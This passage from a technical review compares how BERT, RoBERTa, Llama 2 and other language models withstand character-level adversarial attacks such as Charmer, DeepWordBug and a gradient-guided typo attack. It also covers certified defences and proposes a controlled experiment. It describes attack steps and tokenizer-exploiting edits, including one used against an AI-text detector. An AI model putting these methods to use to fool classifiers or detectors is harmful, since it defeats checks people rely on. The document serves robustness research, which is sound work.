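| SST-2 | DeepWordBug | 81.39% | 3.74 | 50.82% | 5.24 |
| SST-2 | TextBugger | 68.49% | 5.97 | 41.89% | 8.99 |
| SST-2 | Charmer-Fast | 100% | 1.74 | 95.47% | 2.55 |
| QNLI | DeepWordBug | 71.57% | 4.52 | 49.93% | 3.86 |
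| QNLI | TextBugger | 75.77% | 8.16 | 58.92% | 10.59 |
| QNLI | Charmer-Fast | 94.69% | 2.21 | 93.51% | 2.40 |
| RTE | DeepWordBug | 65.67% | 1.64 | 50.97% | 2.67 |
| RTE | TextBugger | 74.13% | 3.38 | 79.61% | 7.76 |
| RTE | Charmer-Fast | 89.55% | 1.36 | 97.10% | 1.68 |

On SST-2, Llama 2 looks much more robust than BERT against DeepWordBug, which has a success rate 31 points lower on Llama 2. With Charmer-Fast, the gap is less than five points, and the attack needs on average less than one more edit for Llama 2 than for BERT.

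Both results can be right. DeepWordBug misspells important words at random, so it does well only if harmful misspellings are common, whereas Charmer-Fast needs just one harmful edit among those it tries. Suppose that each symbol Charmer-Fast tries has an independent 40% chance of fooling a small model and a 10% chance of fooling a large one. A single random try succeeds four times as often on the small model, but an attacker who tries 56 symbols will fool the large model 99.7% of the time and the small one almost always. Llama 2 probably has fewer harmful edits per sentence than BERT, but nearly always has at least one.

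Some of Llama 2's apparent robustness to TextBugger may come from its tokenizer rather than its size. In 29% of the SST-2 sentences that TextBugger altered for BERT, it introduced a character that BERT's tokenizer can represent only as the unknown token. Llama 2's tokenizer breaks unfamiliar characters into bytes, so this tactic doesn't work on it.

The reduced search explains almost none of the SST-2 gap. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues let Charmer-Fast test every position on Llama 2, its success rate rose only from 95.47% to 95.60% on SST-2, compared with 93.51% to 96.82% on QNLI and 97.10% to 98.07% on RTE. With the full search, the attack succeeded more often on Llama 2 than on BERT for both QNLI and RTE.

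#### Accuracy under attack

The tables of results do not list Llama 2's clean accuracy, but it follows from the success rates. On SST-2, the rates for all six attacks on Llama 2 match whole numbers of successes out of 795 (404/795 is 50.82%, for example), so the model must have classified 795 of the 872 sentences correctly. The same calculation for the other datasets gives these approximate figures:

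| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Under DeepWordBug | Under Charmer-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 92.4% | 17.2% | 0% |
| SST-2 | Llama 2 | 91.2% | 44.8% | 4.1% |
| QNLI | BERT | 90.4% | 25.7% | 4.8% |
| QNLI | Llama 2 | 72.3% | 36.2% | 4.7% |
| RTE | BERT | 72.6% | 24.9% | 7.6% |
| RTE | Llama 2 | 74.4% | 36.5% | 2.2% |

Llama 2 is clearly more accurate than BERT under DeepWordBug on all three datasets. Under Charmer-Fast, both models fall below 8% accuracy. BERT does better on RTE, but that dataset has only 277 pairs, and the difference is between 21 correct answers for BERT and 6 for Llama 2.

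Attack success can vary widely between chat models of the same size. On SST-2, DeepWordBug succeeded on 30.72% of the sentences that Vicuna 7B had classified correctly, 20 percentage points below its rate on Llama 2. Charmer-Fast again succeeded much more often, on 91.89% of sentences, with an average of 2.47 edits. It also succeeded on 98.35% of QNLI pairs and 89.05% of RTE pairs.

#### Size or pretraining?

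Llama 2 differs from BERT in size, pretraining text, tokenizer and the way it produces an answer, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. RoBERTa is a partial control because it has nearly the same design as BERT but had longer pretraining on about ten times as much text.

On SST-2, Charmer-Fast needed an average of 2.29 edits to fool RoBERTa, compared with 1.74 for BERT and 2.55 for Llama 2. On QNLI and RTE, it needed more edits for RoBERTa (2.73 and 1.78) than for Llama 2 (2.40 and 1.68). RoBERTa is roughly BERT's size but took about as many edits to fool as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which suggests that pretraining or the tokenizer matters more than size. However, RoBERTa's advantage over BERT is only about half an edit, and the attack still succeeded on RoBERTa at least 91% of the time.

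### Typos in reasoning questions

A model solving a maths problem can go wrong at several steps, whereas classifying a review takes only one. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests how typos affect models that write out their reasoning before answering. In one example, "year" becomes "yar" and "has" becomes "haas", and the model then reverses the relationship between this year's number of novels and last year's.

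Their Adversarial Typo Attack uses gradients in much the same way as Adv-BERT, to choose words and not letters. Each round works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss and shortlist the words with the most influence on it.
2. Pick a word from the shortlist and a letter within it at random, and apply a random typo: a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space.
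3. Repeat step 2 to build a batch of altered questions, then run the model on all of them.
4. Keep the question with the lowest loss and start the next round from it.

The loss is low when the model is likely to reply, "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." The same target reply works for every question, but optimizing for it is an indirect way to cause wrong answers. An attack optimized directly for wrong answers might do more damage.

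The table gives the 2024 results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Gan and colleagues attacked the first four models directly. They gave the other five the questions they had altered to fool Mistral-7B. The last column shows the fall in accuracy after eight edits as a share of the original accuracy.

| Model | No edits | One edit | Four edits | Eight edits | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
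| Gemma-2B | 15.1% | 11.2% | 7.1% | 4.6% | 70% |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9% | 38.7% | 29.8% | 23.1% | 42% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.3% | 21.8% | 14.7% | 10.6% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.7% | 38.6% | 27.1% | 19.2% | 56% |
| Vicuna-13B | 33.4% | 32.4% | 26.2% | 24.3% | 27% |
| Vicuna-33B | 38.2% | 35.3% | 26.4% | 22.5% | 41% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 68.5% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 53.4% | 22% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 72% | 68% | 62% | 58% | 19% |
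| GPT-4 | 88% | 87% | 84% | 81% | 8% |

The two Gemma models are the best test of size here, since they belong to one family and were attacked directly. The larger one lost a smaller share of its accuracy but more percentage points (16.8 against 10.5), because its accuracy was higher to begin with. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, the larger model lost less on both measures. In the Vicuna family, however, the 33B model lost more than the 13B one.

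GPT-4 lost only seven points after eight edits. Gan and colleagues conclude that typos have a negligible effect on a model whose comprehension is close to a human's. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because nobody searched for typos that fool GPT-4. On news items, edits that Charmer found for one model rarely fooled another, even when Charmer could easily fool the second model by attacking it directly. The GPT-4 test also used only 100 questions from each dataset.

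Typos chosen by the attack lowered accuracy much more than random ones. Four random typos lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 43.7% to 39.2%, while four chosen ones lowered it to 27.1%. Gemma-7B lost nothing to random typos but about ten points to chosen ones. Part of the gap between random and chosen typos comes from testing a batch of candidates, not from the gradient.

The attack used extra spaces more often than any other typo. BERT's tokenizer ignores extra spaces, but the Llama 2 and Mistral tokenizers keep them. A newer model can therefore be vulnerable to an edit that doesn't affect BERT and that hardly any reader would notice.

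### Newer models and ordinary typos

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) also found that larger models are more robust to typos. At a typo rate of 10%, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores but did not seem to make them more robust.

*FLUKE* (2025) found that the benefit of model size levels off. On maths problems, its measure of harm from spelling changes fell from 10 for Llama 3.1 8B to 2 for the 70B model, and stayed at 2 for the 405B model. For punctuation changes, the figures were 5, 1 and 5, although differences this small may be noise.

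These results fit the DeepWordBug comparison, in which Llama 2 withstood randomly chosen misspellings much better than BERT did. But they are little evidence of how well a model would withstand the worst typo an attacker could find.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) isolates the effect of retokenization by leaving the text unchanged but splitting it into unusual tokens. On a question-answering test, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B each lost about seven points, from starting scores of 47.56 and 65.33. The larger model's percentage loss was smaller (10.84% versus 14.65%) only because it started from a higher score.

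*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) applies HotFlip to GPT-2 models of several sizes and to Qwen2.5, and compares the tokens it chooses with random substitutes at the same positions. Keeping the positions fixed is a good way to isolate what the gradient adds to the choice of substitute. But the substitutes are whole tokens, so the comparison doesn't test whether gradients help to choose a letter.

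### Newer encoders

ModernBERT was pretrained on far more text than BERT. In *Modeling the Attack*, the adversarially trained ModernBERT detector performed well on text with simple character edits. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random AI-generated text as more likely to be AI-generated than a random human-written one, was about 0.998. This fell to 0.967 when the edits replaced letters with lookalikes.

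A high AUROC can hide failures at the low false-positive rates that detectors need in practice. When the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, it caught only 59.3% of the AI-generated texts altered by a mixture of character attacks. These figures include no matching test of the original BERT, so they don't show how much the newer design helps.

In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) tested five BERT-type models on classifying the sentiment of Arabic tweets. Their three character-level attacks use neither gradients nor any measure of each character's importance, but inserting diacritics, the optional marks that show vowels, still reduced some models' accuracy by 92%.

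The tweets used for training contained no diacritics, so the models could not learn to ignore them during fine-tuning. Some diacritic insertions may also be unfair tests, since a different vowel can change the meaning of an Arabic word. Adversarial training made the models more robust overall, but they remained weak against character edits. MARBERT was the most robust, possibly because its pretraining included dialect as well as standard Arabic and many of the test tweets were in dialect.

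#### More tokens, more errors

In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) found a close link between retokenization and lost accuracy in models built on a large version of ModernBERT. These models read a text and a question and choose one of several named answers. Across 16 kinds of character edit, those that added the most tokens also tended to reduce accuracy the most. The rank correlation was between 0.93 and 0.96 in each of three models, where 1 would mean identical orderings.

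If extra tokens cause the errors, a larger network with the same tokenizer would still have to process the same fragments. But the correlation doesn't establish that they do, because edits that add many tokens usually damage many characters too, and either could cause the errors. The test texts were also synthetic, and all the models shared one underlying encoder. A better test would change the same number of characters each time while varying the number of tokens added.

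## How to compare old and new classifiers fairly

The closest pair of published results for an old and a new classifier comes from AG News. In 2018, HotFlip overturned 98.16% of a character-level CNN-LSTM's correct answers. In 2024, Charmer overturned 98.51% of BERT's. The difference of 0.35 percentage points is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.4. Accuracy under attack was also nearly equal, at 1.7% for the CNN-LSTM and 1.4% for BERT. (Seven of the success rates in the 2024 test match whole numbers out of 942, so BERT must have classified 942 of the 1,000 articles correctly, and 14 of those answers survived Charmer.)

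These figures seem to show that BERT is no more robust than the older model. But the two tests have little in common apart from the dataset:

| | HotFlip on the CNN-LSTM | Charmer on BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Estimates the effect of each edit from gradients | Runs BERT on about 1,700 candidates per round |
| Edit limit | 10% of the characters in the main test, with no separate limit given for this one | 20 edits |
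| Permitted edits | Replacements only | Replacements, insertions and deletions |
| Edits that produce a real word | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Test articles | All 7,600 | The first 1,000 |
| Clean accuracy | 91.7% | 94.2% |
| Input unit | Characters | Subwords |
| Pretraining | None | Yes |

Some of these differences favour Charmer, which had more kinds of edit and exact scores for its candidates. The edit limit could favour either attack. A 10% limit allows 10 edits in a 100-character item, where Charmer could make 20, but it allows 84 in the longest AG News item, which has 844 characters. Only rerunning the attacks would show how far these differences cancel out.

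Both attacks also succeed on nearly every text, so the success rate doesn't show whether a model fails after one edit or ten.

### Ten edits against four

The number of edits seems more informative. HotFlip changed 4.18% of an article's characters on average, which is about ten edits in an article of average length (about 239 characters, calculated from figures that Abad Rocamora and colleagues reported in 2025). Charmer needed 3.68 edits.

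HotFlip and Charmer used different stopping rules, so their results don't show that BERT is nearly three times as fragile. HotFlip's 4.18% comes from a separate test from its 98.16%, one that used a tenth of the articles, allowed insertions and deletions, and required the wrong answer to have at least 50% confidence. Charmer stopped at the first wrong answer, however narrow the margin.

The number of edits needed also depends heavily on the attack. On the same BERT model, CWBA needed about four times as many edits as Charmer, so a weaker search could easily explain why HotFlip needed ten to break the CNN-LSTM. Charmer might have done it with four or fewer.

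Charmer has in fact attacked character-level classifiers, though not that one. In 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used it to test the convolutional classifiers that they had trained to limit the effect of each edit. This allows a comparison with BERT on SST-2, with the same attack and one edit per sentence:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after one edit | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
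| BERT (2024) | 92.4% | 33.3% | 64.0% |
| Constrained convolutional classifier (2025) | 70.0% | 48.8% | 30.2% |

The character-level model did better under attack on both measures, but it lost 22 points of clean accuracy in exchange. An unconstrained model of the same kind would probably be easier to break, so the comparison reflects the effect of the constraint more than the effect of using characters instead of subwords.

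### Separating tokenization from pretraining

The CNN-LSTM and BERT differ in input unit, pretraining, size and architecture all at once. A better experiment would train four kinds of transformer with identical layers:

- characters as input, with random starting weights
- characters as input, with pretraining
- subwords as input, with random starting weights
- subwords as input, with pretraining

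Both pretrained models would learn from the same text, and all four models would train on the same labeled examples. Existing models don't fit this comparison, because a character model such as CANINE differs from BERT in more than its input unit.

Repeating the experiment at three sizes, such as 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters, would show whether model size affects the results. These counts should include only the transformer layers, because subword models have much larger embedding tables than character models. BERT's subword table holds about 23 million parameters (30,000 pieces with 768 parameters each), while a table for 100 characters would hold fewer than 80,000.

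An average AG News article has about 239 characters but only 38 words, so a character model also does several times as much computation on each article as a word model with the same layers. One version of the experiment could match the layers and another could match the computation.

The character model without pretraining may also be a poor classifier. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that transformers without a tokenizer are known to fail at classifying IMDB reviews character by character. A large gap in clean accuracy would make the results under attack hard to interpret. Saving each model at several points during training would let researchers compare versions with similar clean accuracy. Including HotFlip's original CNN-LSTM as a fifth model would connect the results to those from 2018.

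#### Attacking all the models equally hard

Every attack should have the same alphabet, permitted edits and edit limit, and should stop at the first misclassification, but the search method should suit the model. On character models, a HotFlip-style attack can shortlist edits by gradient and then run the model on the shortlist. On subword models, the attack can rank words by gradient and retokenize each candidate before scoring it. Charmer can run on both kinds of model without gradients.

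Researchers also need to tune the settings for each model, using texts outside the test set. CWBA's success rate on ALBERT was 97% in its own paper but 58% in the 2024 test, which shows the danger of skipping this step.

For each text, the experiment would record the fewest edits with which any attack succeeds. If a gradient-guided attack breaks an article with three edits and Charmer breaks it with two, the experiment would record two. Adversarial accuracy at k edits is the share of all texts that the model classifies correctly at first and that no attack breaks with k edits or fewer. Plotting this for every k from 0 to about 10 gives a curve for each model. The curves may differ widely at one or two edits even if they all end near zero.

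Separate curves for the gradient-guided attacks and for Charmer would show how much gradients help, provided that both are given equal computation. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, so counting only queries would favour the gradient-guided attacks.

### Trying every edit

With one edit, researchers can remove any doubt about the attack's strength by trying every possible edit. For the 214 positions in an average SST-2 sentence and an alphabet of 60 characters plus deletion, this takes 214 × 61, or about 13,000 model runs. (Slightly fewer variants are distinct. Doubling the l in "film" gives the same text whether the new l goes before or after the old one.)

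This is practical for a model of BERT's size. The times that Abad Rocamora and colleagues reported for Charmer in 2024 imply about 1,500 runs of BERT per second on one A100 GPU for SST-2. At that speed, all 872 sentences would take about two hours. AG News articles need about 40,000 runs each and BERT reads them more slowly, so 1,000 of them would take about twelve hours. Testing every two-edit variant is not practical, because a single SST-2 sentence has around 85 million of them, which would take about 15 hours.

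The 2025 tests on convolutional classifiers show how close Charmer comes to an exhaustive search. These are the accuracies for one set of models:

| Dataset | Clean | After Charmer's best single edit | After trying every edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80% | 62.20% | 62.07% |
| SST-2 | 69.95% | 48.81% | 48.78% |
| IMDB | 60.60% | 46.87% | 46.73% |

Charmer missed at most 0.14 points. It may miss more on BERT, where its test edit overlooks some vulnerable positions. An exhaustive test would also show whether it does.

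Trying every edit also shows how many cause errors. A model that fails on 2 of a sentence's 13,000 variants and one that fails on 2,000 both count as broken, but the second is far more likely to fail on a random typo.

Researchers could use the same runs to test the gradient directly. They would rank the 13,000 edits by their gradient estimates and check how often the top 100 include an edit that causes an error. If this happens for 90% of the breakable sentences on a character model and 30% on a subword model, the tokenizer is making harmful edits harder to find with the gradient. The test doesn't use a search method, so a badly tuned attack couldn't explain the result.

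### Certified bounds for more than one edit

For larger numbers of edits, an attack gives only an upper limit on accuracy, because a better attack might fool the model on more texts. A certificate is a proof that no combination of up to k edits can change the model's answer on a particular text. Certified accuracy, the share of texts that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof, gives a lower limit.

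The 2025 certificates for convolutional classifiers use the limit described earlier on how much one edit can change the margin. Call that limit G. Suppose that G is 1 and the correct category leads by 2.6. Two edits can reduce the lead by at most 2, so the answer is safe. Three edits might overturn it. In general, the certificate covers

k = ⌊margin / G⌋

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down.

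G is the product of a separate limit for each layer. Levenshtein distance applies only to characters, but the layers output sequences of real-valued vectors, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate these limits with a related measure, the ERP distance. Adding or removing a vector contributes its length to the ERP distance, and replacing one vector with another contributes the distance between them.

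Checking a text this way takes a single forward pass. On AG News, it was about 3,000 times faster than trying every single edit. The price is a loose bound, because the calculation assumes that every layer reacts to every edit as strongly as it possibly can:

| Edits on AG News | Certified accuracy | Accuracy after every edit | Accuracy under Charmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.80% | 62.07% | 62.20% |
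| 2 | 13.93% | Too slow to test | 46.47% |

The true accuracy after two edits could be between 13.93% and 46.47%. The range was much narrower on 50 long news articles, where the best model's certified accuracy at two edits was 75.33% and its accuracy under Charmer was 79.33%.

The method also needs specially trained models. Without the constraint, the SST-2 classifier had a G of about 129, and none of its answers could be certified.

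#### Does any certificate cover BERT?

The convolutional certification method does not carry over directly to BERT-era models. It would need a limit on how much one edit can change the tokenizer's output. Standard transformer layers also have no overall limit on how much their output can change relative to a change in their input. Some earlier methods do certify transformers, but only against synonym swaps, which leave the number of words unchanged.

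*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) came closer by certifying a vote among many runs of RoBERTa. The system makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes each word in each copy with a fixed probability (80% for AG News), classifies what remains and picks the most common answer. RoBERTa is fine-tuned on texts with deleted words so that it can classify incomplete texts.

An edited word can affect only the copies in which it survives. If an attacker changes two words, at least one of them survives in 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of the copies. At worst, the winning category loses 36 points of the vote and a rival gains 36, a swing of 72 points. A vote of 95% to 5% therefore withstands any two changed words. Three changed words could swing the vote by 97.6 points, more than the 90-point lead. A unanimous vote is guaranteed to withstand at most three changed words.

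On AG News, clean accuracy was 93.33%, and at least half of the articles had a certificate for two or more word edits. Such a certificate covers every single-character edit, because a wrong letter changes one word, and a space in the middle of a word changes one word and adds another, which counts as two edits. At least 43% of the articles were therefore both correctly classified and certified against any one-character edit. Each certificate relies on random sampling and holds with 95% confidence.

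The proven guarantee applies to the vote in a system built on a BERT-type encoder. It doesn't cover ordinary RoBERTa, which processes the whole text once and takes no vote.

Newer certificates have not closed this gap. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of each long text than of each short one, which increased the average number of certified edits by more than 50%, but it still certifies a vote among runs of RoBERTa. The certificate in *CluCERT* (2025), designed for large language models, compares texts token by token, so both must have the same number of tokens. If the tokens are subwords, it does not cover even the change from "boston" to "bosfon", which alters the number of tokens.

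For an ordinary BERT classifier, the proposed experiment could give exact results for one edit but would have to rely on attacks for two or more.

### Would a reader still give the same answer?

Some successful attacks change the text's correct label. Hauser and colleagues raised this objection to synonym attacks on BERT in 2021. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy studied how people perceive word-based attacks in 2023 and, according to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, concluded that the leading attacks are perceptible in practice.

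The objection also applies to typos, and it becomes more serious as the search becomes more thorough. An exhaustive test counts a sentence as broken if any of its 13,000 variants changes the model's answer. If "not" becomes "now", a model that interprets the new sentence correctly will change its answer, and the test will count this as a failure. The model that interprets sentences most accurately could therefore lose the most points.

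HotFlip's ban on edits that produce real words would remove this example and the change from "charming" to "harming", but also ordinary typos such as "form" for "from". Such a ban is a useful extra test, but it can't guarantee that the remaining edits preserve the meaning. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that edit distance is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning.

Automatic measures of text quality don't solve the problem either. Perplexity measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. The 2024 Charmer paper reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". A filter based on perplexity would reject the harmless typo before it rejected the sentence with the opposite meaning.

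Human readers are a better check. At least three people who haven't seen the originals should label each altered text, with unaltered texts mixed in to measure how often readers disagree with the dataset's original labels. They should be able to answer "unclear", since forcing them to choose between two labels encourages guessing. Readers should check each model's altered texts separately, because an attack that makes ten edits to fool one model and two to fool another will not damage the texts equally.

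Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 texts correctly and the attack makes it misclassify 600 of those, leaving 30% accuracy. Readers check a random 200 of the 600 and reject 20, or 10%. Removing the same share from the 600 leaves 540 genuine errors and raises accuracy to 36%. With a sample of 200, the 95% margin of error on that correction is about 2.5 percentage points.

The 36% is an upper estimate because some of the rejected texts may have other harmful variants that readers would accept. An exhaustive test would find every harmful variant, so researchers could show readers another one before counting the model's answer as correct.

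### How large a difference is convincing?

With 1,000 texts, a measured accuracy of 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000), or 1.6 percentage points, and a 95% margin of error of about 3.1 points. If two models are tested on different samples of 1,000 texts, the margin for the difference in accuracy is about 4.4 points, so accuracies of 50% and 53% would not show that either model is more robust.

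Testing both models on the same texts makes the comparison more precise, because the texts that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose that, out of 1,000 texts, only the first model survives the attack on 60 and only the second survives on 40. The first is ahead by 2 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points instead of the 4.4 points it could be if each model were tested on different texts.

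Results also vary between training runs. In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on TextGrad's attacks from five random starting points, and Charmer's one-edit success rate had a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points across the five models. A fair comparison would therefore need more than one trained model of each kind, even with a very large test set.

### What each answer predicts

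The experiment could support three simple answers. Pretraining may make models more robust. Subword tokenization may leave models just as fragile and only hide the harmful edits from gradients. Or neither may matter. The table gives invented accuracies after one edit, first when researchers try every edit and then when they use only a gradient-guided attack:

| Answer | Characters, random start | Characters, pretrained | Subwords, random start | Subwords, pretrained |
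|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining helps | 40% / 45% | 60% / 65% | 40% / 45% | 60% / 65% |
| Tokenization only hides the gradient | 40% / 45% | 40% / 45% | 40% / 75% | 40% / 75% |
| Neither matters | 40% / 45% | 40% / 45% | 40% / 45% | 40% / 45% |

If pretraining helps, both pretrained models should do better than the other models under the exhaustive test, even when compared with versions of those models that have the same clean accuracy. If tokenization only hides the gradient, all four models should do equally well under the exhaustive test, but the gradient-guided attack should miss many more errors on the subword models. In that case, a researcher who used only HotFlip-style attacks would report 75% accuracy for the subword models and wrongly conclude that subwords protect them.

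Real results may be less tidy. Subwords could change the exhaustive results themselves, which would mean they actually make models more or less robust. Pretraining could also help character models more than subword models, because a misspelled word keeps most of its characters but may lose all of its familiar subwords. The average effect of pretraining would then be misleading, and the answer for BERT would depend only on the two subword models.
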